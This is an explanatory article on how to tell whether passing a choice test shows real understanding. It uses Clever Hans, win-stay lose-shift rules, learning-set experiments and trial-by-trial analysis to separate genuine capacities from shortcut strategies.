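# Inferring understanding from a passed test: simple response rules, transfer tests and single-trial batteries

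## What a choice test measures and what it is asked to show

In a choice test, a subject repeatedly picks from two or more options, one of which is correct. Psychologists use such tests with animals and infants, who cannot explain how they arrive at an answer, and AI researchers now use them with language models. The experimenter compares the share of correct choices with the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing (one half with two options, one quarter with four). A score well above chance is a pass. The experimenter usually wants to conclude from a pass that the subject has a particular ability, for example that a horse can count or that a model can reason by analogy. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a subject can often score well by a procedure that involves neither counting nor analogy.

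A household example is enough to fix the terms. A parent wants to know whether a daughter can read a clock. Each evening the parent holds up two cards with clock faces, asks which one shows half past three, and hands over a raisin when she points to the correct card. Reading the hands is the *target capacity*, the thing the parent wants to detect. One pair of cards with its question is a *problem*, and each presentation of it is a *trial*, so the same pair on Monday and again on Tuesday makes two trials of one problem. The raisin is the *reward*. It keeps the girl at the table, but it also gives away which card was correct, and on Tuesday she may only need to remember Monday. (Animals often get by on even less, by repeating a choice that paid and dropping one that did not, a habit known as win-stay, lose-shift.)

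A *response rule* is any procedure for choosing that does not use the target capacity. Suppose the right card always shows a half hour and the wrong card a full hour. The girl can then choose correctly every time by picking the card whose long hand points straight down, even though she may not know what three o'clock is. A response rule that earns a passing score on a particular test, as this one does, is a *shortcut*. In a *transfer test*, the tester gives new problems after training to see whether the performance carries over. Here the parent might use cards that both show a half hour, so that the long hand would no longer help.

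### The comparison with chance

The usual way to decide whether a score is far enough above chance is the binomial test. If a subject guesses blindly, with probability c of being right on each of n independent trials, then the probability of k or more correct answers is

P(k or more) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) · c^i · (1 − c)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of n. With two cards and 20 trials, a guesser gets 15 or more right with probability 0.021. In the worked example of Crump Lab's *Binomial Test*, a 50/50 process yields 65 or more successes in 100 with probability 0.001759. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as too improbable to put down to luck, so both scores would pass.

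LibreTexts' *Exact Test of Goodness of Fit* defines the null hypothesis as the claim that the counts match the prediction of some particular theory. Its example is a genetic cross that should give three green peas to every yellow one. In a choice test the theory is blind guessing, and a small probability is a reason to reject only that theory. It does not favour clock reading over the long-hand rule, because neither is part of the calculation. The figure of 0.021 is the probability that the girl would score this well if she were guessing, not the probability that she was guessing.

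A very low score also suggests that a child isn't guessing. If a girl gets 3 right out of 20, something is almost certainly leading her to choose the wrong card.

### When a pass counts as evidence

To get from "not guessing" to "can read a clock" the tester has to ask how often subjects would pass if they had the capacity, and how often if they lacked it. A pass is evidence for the capacity only so far as it is more probable with the capacity than without it. As a ratio:

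P(pass, given the capacity) ÷ P(pass, given no capacity)

A ratio of 1 means that the pass is no evidence either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general rule that evidence supports whichever of two incompatible hypotheses made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Because only the ratio matters, a result that was improbable on both hypotheses can be as informative as one that was probable on both.

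Suppose the clock-card test has 20 trials and a pass mark of 15. A girl who can read clocks but is sometimes careless, and so is right 85% of the time, passes with probability 0.93. A guesser passes with probability 0.021. A pass is about 45 times as likely from the girl who reads clocks as from the guesser, so it is strong evidence for reading over guessing. But suppose the wrong card shows a full hour on 12 of the trials and a different half hour on the other 8. A girl who follows the long-hand rule gets the 12 right and guesses on the 8, so she needs only 3 lucky guesses and passes with probability 0.86. A pass is only about 1.1 times as likely from the girl who reads clocks as from the girl who follows the rule, so it is almost no help in telling them apart.

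This reveals a problem with the denominator of the ratio. "Without the capacity" covers several hypotheses, making it what statisticians call a composite hypothesis, and the probability of passing under it depends on how the tester weights them. If one in ten children who cannot read a clock uses the long-hand rule and the rest guess, the ratio drops from 45 to about 9; if half use the rule, it drops to about 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a school of statisticians, the likelihoodists, who refuse to compute such figures because they find the weights too subjective, while the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law itself. A tester can work around this dispute by naming the rival rules and comparing the capacity with each separately, since a fully specified rule has a definite probability of passing.

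The ratio applies to failures too. A fail counts against the capacity only if a subject that had it would probably have passed. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give the example of dogs and hidden objects in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. Experimenters put a reward in a movable container, carried it behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they cannot keep track of things out of sight. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs and they tracked it instead of the reward. Several other measures now suggest that dogs do have the capacity, so a dog was fairly likely to fail the original task whether or not it could track hidden objects.

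### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a passed test that misled people is that of Hans, a horse in Berlin. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching him with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding him with bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans was answering questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. He appeared to read, spell, tell the time and know the calendar. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe.

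That September thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks. One watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and they saw none. Their report ruled out intentional signals, as well as unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a proper investigation. Much of the public took this to mean that the horse could think, which the commission had not said, and Stumpf later complained of the misreading.

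Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that followed, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up number cards so only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so nobody but Hans could know the total. He alternated these trials with ordinary ones so no one could blame a bad run on a tired or sulky horse.

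| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out which sense he got it through. Hans was right on 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and on 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and on 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. He was right on 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse did not need his eyes.

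Pfungst found the cue that the horse Hans was using. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly without the questioner noticing, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind came out the same way.

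These last trials matter because von Osten had an explanation for the earlier ones. He held that the horse could tell when a questioner did not know the solution and might then be in a mood for pranks. If so, even a horse that could add would quite probably fail with an ignorant questioner, and the ratio would shrink back towards 1. But this does not explain why a horse that can add would tap 14 for 3 plus 4 when the questioner knows the sum is 7, as a horse that watches heads would.

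### Two questions

Hans answered correctly for years, before large crowds and for several different people, and a binomial test would have shown that he performed above chance. But each correct answer was about as likely from a horse responding to head movements as from a horse doing arithmetic, and even a thousand results with a likelihood ratio of 1 favour neither explanation. More demonstrations could only establish whether the behaviour was reliable, not what produced it. Pfungst made progress on that second question by changing the conditions so that the two explanations predicted different results. Stumpf's introduction to Pfungst's book describes the same shift, from the commission's question about tricks to the investigation's question, "What is the mechanism of the process?"

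A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers intended. The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) points out that psychologists regularly check human test batteries for both, but that such checks are largely missing for animal tests. When researchers have repeated animal tests, the results have often been fairly stable. For example, one group of chimpanzees performed similarly overall when tested again on 13 tasks after two years. Such stability suggests that the tests are reliable, but it doesn't show that they measure the intended abilities.

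Von Osten forbade further experiments once he heard the results, and went on exhibiting the horse. Animal psychologists took the lesson more seriously, at least for a time. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, says that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Harlow's Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, standard equipment for testing monkeys, hid the experimenter from the animal partly for this reason. Beran wrote the paper because he kept coming across manuscripts that ignored the rule or offered only an assurance that the experimenter had looked straight ahead. He also cites a study of scent dogs in which handlers reported more alerts at sites where they wrongly believed there was a target scent.

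Some current studies still rely partly on observers to guard against unintended cues. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance* (2026), the experimenter who handled the objects did not know in advance when the correct side would switch, which is a safeguard. For bodily cues in general, an animal trainer watched the experimenters work with the first 6 of 16 horses and reminded them about posture and gaze. The 1904 commission also used expert observers, and they missed the cues.

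Here, *understanding* means having the target capacity and using it to choose. Having the capacity isn't enough, because a girl who can read a clock may still prefer to watch her parent's face. Some authors ask for more. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell wants AI evaluations to go beyond accuracy and examine consistency, robustness, generalization and the mechanism behind the answers. Whether even all of that would establish understanding is disputed.

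Someone designing or judging a choice test can investigate in stages what produces the behaviour. The first stage is to list the response rules that could pass the test and calculate what each would score. The second is to check the trial-by-trial record, because a rule often leaves a pattern there that isn't visible in the total score. The third is to run a transfer test. A stricter design presents many different problems once each, so the subject can't use a reward to learn the answer to a problem it will see again, but even this doesn't rule out some rival explanations. The same steps apply to question benchmarks for AI models and to AI agents that receive feedback as they work.

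## Listing the rules that could pass and calculating their scores

A tester can calculate what a response rule would score before running any trials. The calculation requires only the rule and the test schedule: the number of problems, how often each one comes up, and where the correct option is each time. Win-stay, lose-shift belongs at the top of the list because it works with any stimuli, as long as the tester repeats a problem and the subject finds out whether each choice was right.

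### Win-stay, lose-shift step by step

In *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*, Torsell and Barrett specify how a subject follows the rule of repeating a rewarded choice and dropping an unrewarded one. The subject makes its first choice at random, with every option equally likely. After a failure, it picks at random among the options other than the one that just failed.

Suppose the parent with the clock cards shows one pair six times and asks each time which card shows half past three. The girl cannot read a clock. On trial 1 she guesses, and half the time she is right. If she gets a raisin, she points to the same card on trial 2 and on every trial after it. If she gets nothing, she points to the other card, which must be correct because there are only two. Either way her mistakes end with trial 1, so over n trials

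expected score = 1/2 + (n − 1) = n − 1/2

or, as a share of the trials, 1 − 1/(2n). That is 75% for two trials, 92% for six, 95% for ten and 99% for fifty. Adding repetitions makes a test look more thorough, but it also raises the score of a girl who follows this rule.

More options lower the girl's score, but it stays well above chance. With four cards, she is wrong on trial 1 with probability 3/4, and after each failure she has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right card next. She makes 2.2 errors on average over ten trials, so she scores 78%, while a guesser scores 25%. If she also remembers which cards have failed, she makes 1.5 errors on average and scores 85%.

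### Three problems of ten trials

Now the parent makes three new pairs of cards, each with its own question, and shows each pair ten times. The girl has never seen any of them. Following the rule, she loses at most one point per pair, so she gets 27, 28, 29 or 30 right out of 30, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Her expected score is 28.5. The probability that a guesser gets 27 or more is

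[C(30, 27) + C(30, 28) + C(30, 29) + C(30, 30)] ÷ 2^30 = 4,526 ÷ 1,073,741,824

which is about 4 in a million. A parent who looked only at that figure would be very impressed by a girl who knew nothing about any of the three problems when she sat down.

A subject can also learn from raisins more slowly. Suppose a second girl starts each problem with an error probability of one half, which shrinks by 30% with every trial: 0.5, 0.35, 0.245 and so on. Over ten trials, this adds up to 1.62 expected errors per problem, or 4.9 over the three, so her expected score is about 25 out of 30. She has a habit that grows stronger, rather than a rule for using the last outcome. For comparison, the table also includes the careless clock reader from the previous section, who is right 85% of the time.

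| Subject | Expected score out of 30 | Probability of 20 or more | Probability of 27 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 15 | 0.049 | 0.000004 |
| Learns each pair gradually | 25.1 | above 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Reads clocks, 85% right | 25.5 | above 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Follows win-stay, lose-shift | 28.5 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 20 is the lowest that meets the usual 0.05 threshold, and everyone except the guesser almost always reaches it. Raising the pass mark to 27 makes matters worse, because the girl following the rule is about three times as likely to score that high as the girl who reads clocks. The gradual learner and the clock reader have nearly the same expected score, and no pass mark separates them well.

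*Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes an experiment, published by Thomas and Bailey in 1998, that tested whether rats can learn oddity, in this case by choosing the scented ping-pong ball that smelled different from the others. Each problem ran for five trials. The rats were at chance on the first trial of new problems, so the experimenters concluded that they had no concept of oddity. But on the second trial of problems 16 to 30, the three rats averaged 87% correct. Their total over all five trials would almost certainly have been far above chance, and a reader given only that total could have credited them with the concept. Capuchin monkeys improved more slowly in *What happened?*, a study of whether they use visible traces to find food. They were at chance over the first eight test trials and above chance over a longer run.

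### What lowers the score

The calculation so far has assumed perfect memory, but the rule depends on what the subject remembers. Lougee (1971), in *Retention of information by object discrimination learning set experienced northern bluejays*, distinguishes memory of the rule from memory of which object the subject chose last time and whether that choice was rewarded. His five jays had worked on hundreds of two-object problems before a five-month break. On their first 12 problems afterwards, they chose correctly on 67% of second trials, a level that untrained jays in earlier work had needed at least 100 problems to reach. The birds had therefore kept the rule, but they lost track of the particular objects in a problem within minutes.

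If a subject remembers the last outcome with probability m and otherwise guesses between two options, it is right on each later trial with probability (1 + m)/2. In an experiment by Bessemer that Lougee reports, trained monkeys fell from 93% correct to 75% after a four-minute gap and to 65% after a day. By this simple formula, they remembered the outcome about half the time after four minutes and about three times in ten after a day. A subject that can read clocks doesn't need to remember the last outcome, so a gap between trials would not lower its score for this reason.

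Unreliable reward also lowers the score. In *Hippocampal perineuronal net degradation identifies prefrontal and striatal circuits*, a study of marmosets, the correct picture usually brought a banana milkshake and occasionally a loud noise, and the incorrect picture did the reverse. The odds were 90:10, 80:20 or 70:30. Suppose a marmoset follows the rule strictly and each picture gives its usual outcome with probability p. The marmoset stays with probability p after the correct picture and shifts with probability p after the incorrect one, so each choice after the first is correct with probability p. Its expected score over n trials is therefore 1/2 + (n − 1)p.

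The study counted a discrimination as learned when a marmoset chose correctly on at least 90% of the 30 trials in a session. A strict follower of the rule would meet this criterion in 55% of sessions at 90:10, about 10% at 80:20 and less than 1% at 70:30. A subject that adds up outcomes over many trials and ignores the occasional loud noise can do better.

### Objects and positions

A girl who repeats a rewarded choice may return to the same card or to the same side of the table. If the correct card always lies on the left, both rules score n − 1/2, so the tester cannot tell them apart. If the parent tosses a coin for the side on each trial, the girl who returns to the same side drops to 50%, because the correct card's last position doesn't predict its current one. The girl who returns to the same card still scores n − 1/2, whichever side it is on.

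Researchers almost always randomise sides, but this guards only against the version of win-stay, lose-shift that attaches to positions, not the version that attaches to objects. Readers of a methods section can easily assume it guards against both. Animals can use either version. Torsell and Barrett recount that the psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys came to stay and shift by object when he always put food under the same object, and by position when he always put it on the same side.

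The coin has a weakness of its own, since a short random sequence may be lopsided by luck. A girl who attaches the rule to sides always picks the side that was correct on the previous trial, so on any particular sequence she expects one half plus one point for each time the correct side repeats. The parent can work this out in advance, along with the scores of other rules. Take a sequence in which the correct card lies left, left, right, left, left, left, right, right, left, left:

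| Rule | Expected score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift by card | 9.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift by side | 5.5 |
| Always left | 7 |
| Always right | 3 |
| Alternate, starting left | 4 |
| Alternate, starting right | 6 |

If the parent used this sequence for all three pairs, a girl who always pointed left would get 21 of 30 right and pass at the 0.05 level without looking at the cards. Making each side correct equally often within each problem prevents this. For rules that depend on the previous side, the correct side should also repeat as often as it changes. Thomas points to the quasi-random orders that Fellows published in 1967, which many investigators have used since.

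### Other rules to put on the list

Every list should include a side preference, because these are common in animals. From early in training, most of the 17 rats in *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* shifted after a loss, but a few began with a strong side bias and tended to stay whether they had won or lost. A tester who looked only at these few rats' choices after wins might have thought they were following the win-stay half of the rule.

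A subject may also follow only one half of the win-stay, lose-shift rule, or reverse both halves. Staying after losses and shifting after wins makes sense where food runs out once eaten. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews a series of experiments with two-trial problems, in which the monkey had to use the outcome of the first trial to decide whether to keep its object or change. Different groups had to stay after a win, shift after a win, stay after a loss or shift after a loss. Monkeys could learn all four. Staying after a win was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments they never learned it, though it is what one would expect if reward simply strengthened whatever the animal had just done. A list for a test with feedback should therefore include every rule that bases the next choice on the last outcome.

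Following one visible cue is the most varied rule on the list, because the cue can be almost anything, such as size, brightness, wear or the length of a question. If the cue marks the correct option on a share c of the problems and is absent from the rest, a subject that follows it and otherwise guesses scores c + (1 − c)/2. The tester may also be unable to perceive the cue. Langworthy and Jennings tested rats with scented balls in a 1972 experiment, but their report left unclear whether food lay only under the correct ball. If so, Thomas notes, the rats may have found the correct ball by smelling the food. He and his co-workers put food in every well.

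Animals can also use familiarity as a cue. Medin describes monkeys that had some of the test objects in their home cages beforehand. When those objects were always correct, or always incorrect, the monkeys used familiarity to score above chance on the first trial of a problem. When only some of the familiar objects were correct, the monkeys did no better on that trial than monkeys without the experience.

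A subject can combine rules. If a cue makes the first choice correct with probability q, and the subject then uses win-stay, lose-shift, the expected score on a two-choice problem with n trials is n − (1 − q). Even a slight cue can raise the first-trial score above chance, which win-stay, lose-shift alone would not do.

Finally, a subject may remember a problem from an earlier session. When Mason, Blazek and Harlow unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, young monkeys scored above chance on the first trials, although Harlow doubted that his trained monkeys could do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. Strong trained four monkeys heavily on 72 pairs of objects, and they were about 90% correct when retested after 30 to 210 days. Medin cites both results. A problem is new to a subject with this kind of memory only if its objects are new.

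### How the rule entered psychology

Edward Thorndike, who studied cats, dogs and chicks in the 1890s, held that animals learn gradually. According to his law of effect, satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the response and the situation, and discomfort weakens it. The gradual learner in the worked example is a simple case of this law. The gestalt psychologists, relying mainly on Wolfgang Köhler's studies of chimpanzees, held that animals could also solve a problem suddenly, by insight.

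By the 1940s several people suspected that experience with problems changed the way an animal learned. According to Thomas (1999), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, the primate researcher Robert Yerkes suggested in 1943 that a smooth learning curve might hide that a subject was learning to learn. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had described the same idea a year earlier and called it deutero-learning. He drew imaginary graphs of it but thought experiments on it would be almost impossible.

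Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects that were easy to tell apart. Food lay under the same object throughout each problem, while the objects changed sides at random. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, the next 200 lasted six and the last 112 lasted nine. The monkeys could only guess on trial 1, so the score on trial 2 was the interesting one. On the first 8 problems, Medin reports, they were right on 52% of second trials and improved slowly from there. On the last 112, they were right on more than 90% of second trials. Some eventually solved 20 to 30 problems in a row with no error after the first guess.

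Harlow published this in 1949 and called what the monkeys had acquired a learning set. Children given a similar task improved in the same way, but faster. In a 1944 paper he had already described monkeys that solved new pairs in a single trial, and said that in gestalt terms they were learning "insightfully". In 1949 he argued that a learning set freed the animal from the slow trial and error Thorndike had described. Medin points out that the monkeys usually had plenty of practice at moving objects for food before the problems began, so growing used to the apparatus could not fully explain their improvement. They also could not have carried over a preference for some feature of the correct objects, because a feature that went with food in one problem might not in the next.

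The second-trial score tells us more than it seems to. If s is the probability that a monkey stays after a correct first choice and f the probability that it shifts after a wrong one, then, with a first choice that is right half the time,

second-trial score = (s + f)/2

A score of 52% is barely different from what a monkey would get by ignoring the first outcome. Torsell and Barrett put the score in the final problems at 97%, which requires both s and f to be at least 0.94. The monkeys were by then behaving almost exactly as the rule prescribes. More recent experiments show the same jump, though not always to such a high level. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, three monkeys working alone scored 50 to 53% on the first run through new problems and 80 to 92% on the second.

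### Insight, cues and hypotheses

According to *Structure learning in action*, the monkeys had learned the abstract structure of the task, which is that one object in each pair brings a reward and the other does not. On that reading, the monkey only has to find out which object is rewarded in each new problem. Two theorists in the late 1950s gave more specific accounts of what determines the monkey's choice.

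Frank Restle's 1958 mathematical model divides the cues in a learning-set experiment into those valid in every problem, those valid only within one problem, and those never valid. The colour of the correct object belongs to the second class and its side to the third. Forming a learning set means learning to use the first class and ignore the others. Medin presents the model in terms of cues and does not call it win-stay, lose-shift. But in Harlow's task, the natural candidate for a cue valid in every problem is whether the object chosen on the previous trial was rewarded. A monkey guided by that cue makes the same choices as one following win-stay, lose-shift.

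Marvin Levine, a student of Harlow's, named the rule. In 1959 he assumed that a monkey chooses by hypotheses, consistent patterns of response such as "go left", "take the object I like" or "win-stay, lose-shift, object". Reward acts on the whole pattern. The correct hypothesis is rewarded on every trial after the first and grows stronger, while the others are rewarded about half the time and fade. Harlow had looked for patterns in the monkeys' errors, such as clinging to one object or one side, or trying the neglected object after a win. Levine also included the pattern that produces correct choices, and he could estimate from the sequences of choices how much each pattern contributed.

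This rule requires no insight beyond how to use the last outcome, and it accounts for the monkeys' nearly perfect scores on objects they have never seen. Whether it is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. If the tester wants to know whether a subject can learn from a single outcome and apply the lesson at once, the rule is the target capacity, and the monkeys have it. The rule is a shortcut when the test is meant to show whether a subject recognises oddity or reads clocks, and a subject that has learned it elsewhere will use it on the test.

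Medin thought that even the win-stay, lose-shift explanation assumed too much abstraction in the monkeys, or at least left too much out. The rule also solves reversal problems, in which the tester switches the correct object partway through, so a monkey that had learned it on ordinary pairs should handle reversals straight away. In several studies the training did help monkeys, but the transfer was incomplete. (Chimpanzees trained on reversals did solve new pairs straight away.) A monkey that strictly followed the rule would also do equally well after a correct or an incorrect first choice, but early in training monkeys usually did better on a problem after a correct first choice, and late in training they did better after an error.

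Medin proposed instead that rewards on earlier problems raise the payoff a monkey expects from similar-looking objects. The monkey then attends to the objects and neglects which side each is on, so a small difference between the two objects is enough to decide its choice. His computer simulation produced learning curves of the usual shape and reproduced the change in the effects of wins and losses, but he said the theory still needed testing. The evidence against a pure rule seems to me stronger than the evidence for his theory. For test design, both accounts imply that one trial with feedback can reveal the answer after enough similar problems.

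### How a reinforcement learner could arrive at the rule

Torsell and Barrett ask whether an animal that starts out as Thorndike described could come to follow win-stay, lose-shift through reward and punishment alone. In their first model, a simulated monkey draws a ball from an urn on each trial to decide whether to attend to objects or sides. It then draws from a second urn to pick one of the two objects, or from a third to pick left or right. Each urn begins with one ball of each kind. After a success, the monkey adds balls of the kinds it drew, which makes the same draws more likely next time. After a failure, it removes some. The object and side urns are reset for each problem, but the attention urn carries over, so the monkey can learn over many problems that objects matter and sides do not.

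The amounts added and removed grow during the experiment. For choices of object or side, a win at first adds 1 ball and a loss removes a quarter of one, and both amounts rise by 0.0004 after every trial. At the start of the experiment, if a monkey that attends to objects wins the first trial of a problem, the second trial begins with two balls against one, so the monkey stays with probability 0.67. If it loses, the second trial begins with three quarters of a ball against one, so it shifts with probability 0.57. By the end of Harlow's schedule of 3,808 trials, a win adds about 2.5 balls and the monkey stays with probability 0.78, while a loss removes more than the single ball there was, so the monkey shifts almost every time.

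The simulated scores on trials 2 to 6, averaged over each block of problems, stay within 6 percentage points of Harlow's. The fit is poorest in the first and last blocks. Punishment is essential to the fit, because without it a monkey that guesses wrong on trial 1 learns nothing and guesses again on trial 2. Even if the monkey always repeats a rewarded choice, its second-trial score then cannot exceed (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%.

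In this model the amounts grow regardless of what happens to the monkey, which Torsell and Barrett regard as a reason not to treat it as an account of real learning. In their second model the amounts depend on experience. If the monkey repeats a rewarded choice and is rewarded again, later rewards count for 2% more; if the repeat fails, they count for 2% less. If it repeats a failed choice and fails again, later punishments count for more; if the repeat succeeds, they count for less. The amounts stay the same when the monkey has switched between attending to objects and attending to sides, because the two choices are then not comparable.

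Across 1,000 runs of this model, each with 1,000 problems of ten trials, the average score over the last 100 problems was 92.9%, close to the 95% expected from strictly following the rule. The score stayed below 90% in 47 runs. In 45 of those, the simulated monkey had learned to attend to sides and was performing at chance.

So an animal could learn the rule by ordinary reinforcement, without insight. It is unclear whether Harlow's monkeys did. A version of the first model that multiplies the amounts by 1.0005 after each trial, instead of adding to them, fits the data about as well, although it describes a different kind of learning. Harlow's curves are averages over eight animals, and Torsell and Barrett note that choosing between such accounts would require records from individual monkeys.

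## Reading the trial-by-trial record

Several rules have nearly the same expected score, so the total cannot distinguish them, but the order of right and wrong choices often can. To use that order, the tester has to record, for every trial, the problem, what lay on each side, which option the subject took, whether a reward followed, and how long the subject waited before choosing again. The waiting time matters a good deal in rats.

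### Two records of 27 right out of 30

Two girls each get three pairs of clock cards, with ten trials per pair, and both choose correctly 27 times. In their records, 1 stands for a correct choice and 0 for an error:

| Pair | First girl | Second girl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111111111 | 1110111111 |
| 2 | 0111111111 | 1111110111 |
| 3 | 0111111111 | 1111111101 |

The first girl made three errors in 30 trials, one on the first trial of each pair. Three errors can fall among 30 trials in C(30, 3) = 4,060 ways, so three errors placed at random would produce this pattern once in 4,060 cases. If she followed win-stay, lose-shift, her three errors could only have fallen on those first trials.

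A total of 27 has probability 0.125 under the rule and 0.17 for a clock reader who is right 85% of the time, so the total alone slightly favours clock reading. The first girl's full record also has probability 0.125 under the rule, but only 0.15³ × 0.85²⁷, or about 0.00004, for the clock reader. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3,000, meaning that a girl who follows the rule is about 3,000 times as likely to produce this record as one who reads the clock.

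The second girl's record is weaker evidence than it looks. A strict follower of the rule could not have produced it, but real subjects don't follow rules perfectly. If a girl following the rule departs from it on one in nine of the later trials, the careless clock reader is only about four times as likely as she is to produce this record. That difference comes entirely from the three first trials. The second girl got all three right, which a girl who knows nothing would do one time in eight.

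### First trials

The first-trial score is the share of problems on which the subject chooses correctly before any feedback on that problem. Win-stay, lose-shift alone cannot raise it above chance. Each problem has one first trial, so a test with three problems has only three trials that can show the subject is using more than that rule, whether the test lasts 30 trials or 300. With two options, a test needs at least five problems to reach the 0.05 threshold, and with five the subject must get every first trial right (probability 1/32 by chance).

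The tester should calculate the score separately for early and late problems. An animal cannot know at first that the experimenter wants it to choose the odd object or the larger one, so even an animal that recognises the relation may start at chance.

### Staying, shifting and the learning curve

The next two measures describe how the subject uses the last outcome. They are s, the probability of staying after a reward, and f, the probability of shifting after a miss. In the previous section they covered only the second trial of each problem, but here they cover every trial. The first girl stayed after all 24 rewards and shifted after all 3 misses. The second stayed after 21 of 24 rewards and shifted after all 3 misses.

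These figures are close together because the same card stays correct throughout a problem. A girl who can read clocks also returns to the correct card after a raisin and moves to it after a miss, so if she is right 85% of the time, both probabilities are 0.85. We would therefore expect high values from either girl. The measures are more useful when the correct answer changes unpredictably between trials, because a subject that knows the answer will then repeat its last choice about half the time, whether that choice was right or wrong.

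To allow for a preference that looks like win-stay, such as a side bias, the tester can subtract the probability of staying after a miss from the probability of staying after a reward:

effect of the last outcome = s − (1 − f) = s + f − 1

This is 0 for a subject that always picks the same side and 1 for a strict follower of the rule.

Some experimenters have tried to remove preferences by showing a monkey one object on trial 1, with or without food under it, and adding a second object on trial 2. In the experiments Medin reviews, an empty first trial reduced later errors more than a rewarded one did. He was reluctant to draw a conclusion from this for two reasons. The monkeys had already practised moving single objects for food and might have stopped paying attention to them. Any liking for new objects would also draw the monkeys to the second object, which is the right choice only after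 an empty trial.

Monkeys may also confuse the object with its position. Harlow calculated the ratio of errors on the trial when the correct object first changed sides to errors on similar trials when it had not yet moved. A ratio of 1 suggests that the monkey was not relying on the side, and Harlow's ratios approached 1 with training. In a 1953 experiment that Medin also cites, Davis, McDowell and Thorson found that such errors became fewer but the ratio did not fall.

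The last measure is the learning curve within each problem, which is the share correct on trial 1, trial 2 and so on, averaged over problems. The subjects from the previous section have these expected curves:

| Subject | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 5 | Trial 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows win-stay, lose-shift | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learns each pair gradually | 50% | 65% | 76% | 88% | 98% |
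| Reads clocks, 85% right | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The gradual learner and the clock reader had almost the same expected total, but their curves look very different. Averaging across problems can mislead here too. If a girl learns one pair at trial 2, another at trial 4 and the third at trial 7, her average rises smoothly even though she learned each pair suddenly. The tester should look at the separate problems before describing the curve.

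### Levine's hypothesis analysis

Levine, who held that monkeys choose by hypotheses, worked out how to infer the hypotheses from short sequences of choices. One choice fits many rules, but a sequence fits fewer. Suppose each problem lasts three trials and the correct card changes sides. A girl whose first choice is left (L) would continue like this:

| Correct sides | Chooses correctly | Always left | Win-stay, lose-shift by side | Lose-stay, win-shift by side |
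|---|---|---|---|---|
| L L L | L L L | L L L | L L L | L R R |
| L L R | L L R | L L L | L L L | L R R |
| L R L | L R L | L L L | L L R | L R L |
| L R R | L R R | L L L | L L R | L R L |

When the correct card stays on the left, three of the four rules lead to the same choices. When it is on the left, then the right, then the left, a girl who does the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift gets a perfect score. Only the order left, right, right distinguishes all four rules, but a girl tested only on that order could memorize it. The tester therefore uses every order equally often.

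The analyst then compares how often each sequence occurs with how often random choice would produce it. A girl choosing at random stays on one side for all three trials in a quarter of problems. If she does so in 70% of them, and in each problem she either follows a side preference or chooses at random, she must be following the preference in 60% of the problems, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

In *Learning and transposition of an extended sameness-difference concept*, Scanlon and King (1976) tested seven capuchin monkeys with a modified version of the method. The monkeys chose between two rows of three blocks. Each row had two identical blocks and one odd one, and half a raisin lay under the row with the odd block in the middle. After 60 days of 12 problems a day, four of the seven monkeys were scoring above chance.

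Monkeys in both groups almost never used win-stay, lose-shift by side. The three that failed kept a strong side preference until the last ten days. The four that succeeded had chosen at random on many problems early in training and had gradually lost what side preference they had. Side preference and random choice both earn 50%, so the total score would not have distinguished them. Scanlon and King suggest that a monkey must give up its favourite side, then chooses at random for a while, and only then finds the correct rule. The pattern also appeared in an earlier experiment with other capuchins, but the groups are very small.

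### Tracking a rule from trial to trial

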